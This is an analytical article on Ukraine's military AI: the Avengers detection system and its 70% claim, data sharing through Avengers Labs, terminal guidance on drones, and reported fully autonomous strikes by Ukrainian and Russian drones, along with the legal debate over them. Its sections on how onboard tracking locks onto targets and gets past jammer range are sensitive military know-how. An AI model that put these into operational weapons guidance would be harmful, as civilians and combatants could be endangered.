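At the London Defence Conference in May 2025, Chernohorenko said that Avengers detected about 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video, in about 2.2 seconds. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from August 2026, says that the system detects "70% of all enemy targets". Its later *Smart weapons* again gives 70% of the equipment shown in Vezha and 2.2 seconds for each piece. The August wording is misleading, because the software can only detect targets that appear in the video it analyses. If the 70% now included infantry,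 who are much harder to spot than vehicles, the system would have improved a great deal, but it is more likely that the ministry is repeating an old result.

Suppose drones film 100 Russian vehicles clearly enough for a person to see them. Avengers finds 70. The 30 it misses are probably the difficult ones, such as vehicles under nets or at the edge of the picture, so an operator who looks only at the software's boxes will keep missing the same kinds of target.

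The 70% figure also doesn't count false alarms. If Avengers draws 70 correct boxes and seven around other things, such as farm machinery or a civilian van, the operator sees 77 boxes and 91% of them are right. If it draws 210 false boxes, the operator sees 280 and only 25% are right. At ten seconds a box, checking them takes 13 minutes in the first case and 47 in the second. An operator who keeps dismissing false boxes may also dismiss a real tank, while one who has learned to trust the software may accept a civilian van as a target.

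Both systems detect 70% of the vehicles. Developers can raise that figure without improving the model by lowering the score a box needs to appear on the screen, but this also produces more false alarms. Most drone video shows empty fields and trees. One false box per stream would mean 100,000 false alarms a month, or more than 3,000 a day.

The ministry has not published a false-alarm rate or explained how it measured the 70%. The figure's meaning depends, for example, on whether the test used clear summer footage or footage from a typical winter week, and whether a tank found in one frame out of 500 counted as detected. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says Avengers can find camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or poor light, but gives no separate rate for those conditions.

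The software is useful mainly because it can go through feeds that nobody has time to watch. The 2.2 seconds matter less, since saving a few seconds on detection barely shortens even a three-minute chain.

### Opening the footage to companies and allies

The ministry's collection behind Avengers holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, mostly from DELTA. On 12 March 2026 the cabinet adopted Resolution No. 310, which lets outsiders train their own models on these frames through a platform called Avengers Labs. In the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, Fedorov argued that partners would get data from a modern war and Ukraine would get better autonomous systems sooner.

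Companies bring their models to the platform instead of receiving the footage, and the rules forbid them to copy, extract or pass on what is in the databases. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of the resolution by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, sets out the other terms. Applicants must show that they have no links to Russia and are not under sanctions, and the ministry has 30 days to review a proposal. Licences are non-exclusive and state where and for how long the company may use the material, and how the ministry will check that use. Foreign companies may have to pay, but Ukrainian ones do not.

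Foreign defence ministries can join under a treaty or a separate agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, states under certain EU arms restrictions, states with serious gaps in their money-laundering controls, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. Exports of the resulting military products need a permit from Ukraine's export-control service.

More footage won't automatically produce better models. Walrus, the call sign of a developer who builds AI drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that label quality mattered far more than model quality (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*). Labelling is also the slowest and most expensive part of the work, and the footage is often scattered among units and databases.

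One task of the A1 Defence AI Centre is to sort this out. The ministry launched the centre in March 2026 with £500,000 from Britain. Its chief executive, Danylo Tsvok, previously led AI work at the digital ministry. He told Macaulay (2026), in *Ukraine gets down to AI business*, that A1 would be the government's in-house developer of defence technology. The centre plans to set common data standards and build simulations where developers can test software on battlefield data before sending it to the front.

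The British money is worth only about four recent Brave1 grants. Macaulay also warns that a central office could slow down the workshops and units that gave Ukraine its advantage. DELTA's history supports that worry, since volunteers built the first version, but it also supports the case for A1, because DELTA reached the whole military only after the ministry took it up. K4, an accelerator for military AI start-ups that the government announced in July 2025 with German support, is a less encouraging precedent. It promised four grants of $250,000, but by June 2026 nobody had announced the winners.

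### Who controls the data

Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs on 24 August 2026, when Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement in Kyiv. In return, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and companies. Three days later, a defence source told Janes, a defence publication, that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

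The first trial uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect people approaching a British defence site. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* says the technology will protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors", but does not explain which Ukrainian data would help. Soldiers gathered the data to fight an invasion, and some Ukrainians may object to its use against demonstrators in a friendly country.

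Security is a more immediate concern for the people who supply the footage. Walrus warned that the footage could reveal where units operate, how they fight and how they choose targets. Keeping it on a controlled platform reduces that danger but does not remove it, because a careless or dishonest user could still learn a lot from what the platform shows. Ukraine also keeps some of its cloud systems abroad, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. That puts them beyond the reach of most Russian missiles but makes Ukraine depend on its hosts.

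The ban on copying footage also does not control how a model trained on that footage is used. Ukraine can set an expiry date and a list of permitted countries in the licence, but it will find it hard to check that a foreign army follows these terms once the army has installed the model in its own weapons.

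## Self-guiding drones and what the officials said about autonomy

Avengers finds targets for people who watch drone video from a distance. A much smaller model can run on a cheap computer beside the drone's camera and steer the drone as well as find targets. Ukrainian firms train such models on small sets of footage so that the models fit the hardware and developers can update them quickly, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote the report in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

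### How terminal guidance works

When the pilot marks a target, the software stores the patch of the image that contains it. In each new frame, the software searches near the patch's last position for the closest match. If the match has drifted left, the drone turns left to bring the target back to the middle. The target looks larger as the drone approaches, so the software keeps updating the stored patch. The tracking runs on board and needs no link to the pilot.

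The simplest systems, known as pixel-lock, follow a pattern of light and dark without classifying the object. Others also recognise vehicle types, so they can suggest targets before the pilot marks one.

Bondar found that the range at which a drone can lock onto a target had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre on average in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. The portable jammers that Russian troops place around valuable equipment cover a radius of only 200–300 metres, so a pilot can now lock on before the drone enters that radius. At 100 km/h, the drone then crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If a more powerful jammer cuts the link just after a lock at one kilometre, the drone flies for 36 seconds while nobody can call it off.

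Terminal guidance also solves problems other than jamming. The pilot's picture can lag by two or three seconds, and in that time a lorry at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres. Onboard software avoids this radio delay. It also needs less skill, and soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

The guidance software fails when the camera cannot see well. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the picture, and smoke can hide the target completely. If a lorry passes behind some trees, the software may lose it, or settle on a similar lorry when the view clears. Even if the software works perfectly, a drone that hits a decoy is wasted. Bondar reports that recognition software can expose some decoys that fool people, but new decoys and camouflage confuse the software too, so developers have to keep retraining it.

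Sources disagree on whether AI drones can hit moving vehicles. Bondar's report credits two Ukrainian systems with hitting vehicles moving at up to 64 and 80 km/h. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Manufacturers tend to quote their best results, so crews at the front have probably had worse results.

### Hit rates and how many drones have it

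Bondar's report puts the success rate of ordinary FPV drones at around 10–20%, and that of drones with autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, at around 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs five to ten ordinary drones for each hit, but only one or two with autonomous navigation. She describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, although her ranges imply a factor of 3.5 to 8.

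The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already hit their targets on 30–50% of flights, so the software would at most multiply their hit rate by about two and a half. The figures come from interviews rather than a controlled comparison, and some of the people interviewed sell the technology. A drone guided by the software will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

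Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in quantity in 2024, when they made up 10,000 of the nearly two million drones it ordered, or 0.5%. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. If half of a fixed number of drones become three or four times as likely to hit, total hits rise to between 2 and 2.5 times the old level, so Breaking Defense's (2025) description of this as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" is far too high.

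It is unclear how close Ukraine came to that goal. *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* (Macaulay, 2025) reported that over 100 Ukrainian companies were developing drones with machine vision in autumn 2025. But *Enter the killer robots*, a May 2026 New York Times article by Kramer, described AI in Ukrainian weapons as still in its infancy and most useful for helping pilots recognise hidden targets. No reliable public figure exists for the share of frontline drones that had terminal guidance in 2026.

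Outsiders also struggle to tell what the software on a given drone does. Ukraine uses the American-designed Hornet to attack Russian convoys, and the drone can apparently fly itself and identify targets. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that the AI's exact role is very hard to establish. Video of a strike may not show whether a person or software chose the target.

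### Fedorov's changing forecasts

Fedorov has expected fully autonomous weapons for years. In an Associated Press interview published in January 2023, he called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". In February 2024 he promised a Ukrainian equivalent of Russia's Lancet attack drone with machine vision, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated machine-vision drones a month later, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

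By July 2025 he was more cautious. He said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* that full autonomy might still be years away and would need a lot of research and money. His nearer-term goal was to let a pilot in any Ukrainian city fly a drone at the front, because Russia had formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt drone crews. Brave1 was preparing a grant programme for AI on the battlefield.

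In September 2025 he told Macaulay that his ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones. This was a goal for terminal guidance and similar aids, not a plan to let every drone choose its own targets. He said the priority was to get a drone to its target after it lost its connection, and "automated missions" would come next. But the video he showed at the same conference was much more ambitious, with a promise of a front line held by robots instead of people.

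As defence minister, Fedorov told Kramer in an interview published in May 2026 that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and argued that countries that had them would be safe. He said "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides added that the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. But the ministry's training data includes infantry and shows how people run or hide as drones close in, which weakens that reassurance.

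On 30 July 2026, two weeks after his dismissal, Fedorov described the next stages of the war in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). Remote control would come first, then autonomous systems attacking targets, and finally "autonomous drones fighting autonomous drones". He thought sensors, automatic gun turrets and drones could replace most frontline infantry.

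Kushnerska and Chernohorenko have said much less publicly about human control than Fedorov has. Chernohorenko's best-known remarks on military AI concern the speed and detection rate of Avengers, a system in which a person still decides whether to strike. Neither woman's public record shows whether she shared Fedorov's view that machines should eventually make that decision.

### What the Army of Robots is supposed to do

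When Fedorov launched his private venture, the Army of Robots, in September 2026, he aimed for a humanoid robot to kill a Russian soldier within six months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*, which cites Ukrainska Pravda. That deadline would fall in late March 2027. The project's website calls for "full autonomy" and a "Manhattan Project for Physical AI".

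The first jobs Fedorov described for humanoids are much more modest, such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor. Other robots would carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and hold positions. He wants tens of thousands of machines at $10,000–20,000 each (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*). At those prices, 30,000 would cost $300–600 million, a small sum compared with Ukraine's spending on drones. The hard part is building a humanoid at that price that can cross mud and shell holes under fire.

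YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that his second goal is to take a Russian position without infantry within a year. Zelenskyy had already announced such a capture in April 2026, so Fedorov either has something more ambitious in mind or does not regard the April operation as proof that the method works.

Robots that attack without infantry can still have human operators. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces destroyed Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. CSIS notes that people controlled all of them remotely.

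### The ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a much more radical test. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, said that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front in a setting called "Terminator Mode". They had no link to a pilot, sent back no video, and attacked whatever they found in the area they searched. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

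Piloted drones later flew over the area, and their crews concluded that the ten test drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody saw the attacks. The test took place near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, where other weapons could have killed the soldiers.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account, according to Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. On the other hand, he said that his company had not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, and he would be unlikely to add that if he were only trying to sell drones. He also told the story at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, although it contradicts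 official policy. The test probably took place, but the deaths are less certain, and the magazine's headline is more definite than the evidence justifies.

### The strikes in Crimea

In his July interview with Kramer, Fedorov said a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot had flown test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production.

He had been defence minister until two weeks earlier, so he was in a position to know. But he gave no dates, number of flights or list of targets, and did not say whether the drones hit the right targets. No deaths from these strikes were on record by late August. He also had an interest in the drone, which he had named among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

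The two accounts support each other only loosely, because Kokhanovskyy described drones that attacked everything in an area, including people, while Fedorov gave no details of which targets the drones he described could select. Neither account shows that Ukraine uses such weapons routinely.

### The rule that a person must decide

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person, but accounts of the exact rule differ. According to Mako, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of "target interception". Taken literally, this would ban terminal guidance, which Ukraine openly buys. An earlier article in Small Wars Journal, from June 2026, describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. This makes more sense because it would let software steer the drone but not pick the target. Neither article quotes the rule or identifies the law or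 order that contains it.

Bondar found in March 2025 that Ukraine had no formal legal or policy definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon. Without one, commanders can disagree about what the ban covers. For example, a pilot might mark a lorry in a column, but if the link fails and the software switches to the lorry behind it, the drone hits a different target from the one the pilot confirmed.

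She instead described a practice in which operators confirm targets and can override the software while they have a link. The military expected people to make the decision to attack, but wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else. Fedorov's vision of machines doing all the fighting goes beyond this.

If the ban already existed in 2024, Kokhanovskyy's test and the Crimean strikes each broke it unless somebody had granted an exception. Kokhanovskyy wants the rules relaxed, though his interceptor battery still requires a person at the last step.

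Limits on autonomy are easiest to relax for interceptors. Attack drones have no crew, so an interceptor that mistakes one Russian drone for another kills nobody on board. The main dangers are falling debris and hitting a crewed aircraft by mistake.

### Russia's own autonomous drones

In March 2025 Bondar said that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). That may already have been out of date, because an article from Ukrainian state media traces a new autonomous Russian drone to strikes on Sumy in February 2025 (Khomenko, *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*).

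A year later Bondar had changed her assessment, writing in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found no equipment for linking to a pilot but enough computing power to recognise targets. The drones also flew in groups and appeared to coordinate using markings visible to their cameras.

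The best-documented case is a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with a pilot. The memory was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the stored images of the terrain and the types of target in the code.

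Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an obvious interest in the story. But reporters photographed the computers in two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The evidence that no pilot was flying the drones is strong, but the claim that software chose the final target rests on the experts' reading of the code.

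Russian operators had sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software was supposed to find the propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there. A pilot might have avoided the building but would have aimed at the same tanks, because people had already decided to attack a civilian site. Autonomy made the attack harder to jam but less accurate.

### The case for removing the pilot

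Fedorov's main argument is that machines should fight so that Ukrainian soldiers don't have to, which is powerful in a country with fewer people than its enemy. Half a dozen ordinary soldiers Kramer interviewed backed his drive to reduce the number of people at the front, though some commanders thought he was out of touch with the trenches. His argument mostly supports remote control rather than autonomy, because a piloted ground robot keeps a driver out of danger just as well as an autonomous one, as long as the link holds.

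Jamming is therefore the better reason for autonomy. Terminal guidance helps only once the pilot has seen the target. If jamming cuts the link 20 kilometres before that point, the drone can still fly to a fixed location such as a fuel depot, but it cannot attack a moving air-defence launcher unless its software can find one. Autonomy would also let one person launch many drones, leaving fewer pilots near the front for Rubicon to hunt.

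If only Ukraine obeyed a ban, Russia would still have weapons that Ukrainian jammers cannot stop. This is a good reason to develop defences and test what autonomous drones can do, but it does not show that Ukraine needs to use them against people.

Fedorov's comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and a single one can destroy a city. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and anyone can buy one through a reseller. Both sides now have autonomous drones in some form, and neither has been deterred.

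### Law, accountability and the value of a click

The International Committee of the Red Cross firmly opposes AI weapons that act without people, though some experts argue that such weapons are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a translation of a New York Times report. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and take precautions. Software may identify a tank more reliably than a tired pilot, but it is much less suited to judging whether the men beside the tank are surrendering, or whether hitting it is worth the risk to a family in the next house.

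The drones that Kokhanovskyy described made no such judgements. Whoever launched them had to be sure that the area contained no civilians, wounded men or prisoners, and that none would enter it during the flight. That may be possible for a few minutes on an empty stretch of front, but not in a town.

Self-guiding drones also make accountability harder. Mako asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state would be to blame for a wrongful attack. He acknowledges that the commander who launches the drone remains legally responsible, but investigators may have nothing to examine, because a drone with no link leaves no video or operator's log. The e-points system gives units a modest incentive to keep their drones transmitting, because a drone that transmits nothing cannot supply its share of the video evidence.

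Andrew Hoskins, a scholar of war and media, raises a different objection, that human confirmation is illusory. He has a point, because a pilot under pressure may have only a few seconds to judge a blurred shape and can come to trust the software too much, just as an Avengers operator can. Terminal guidance then reduces the pilot's control to a single click. But a pilot can still decline to mark a civilian van, and nobody had that chance with the ten drones near Chasiv Yar. The sensible response is to keep the confirmation and give pilots clearer pictures and more time.

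States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without agreeing on binding rules. Before the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, a growing number of states wanted to negotiate a new treaty, while the United States, China and Russia tended to resist.
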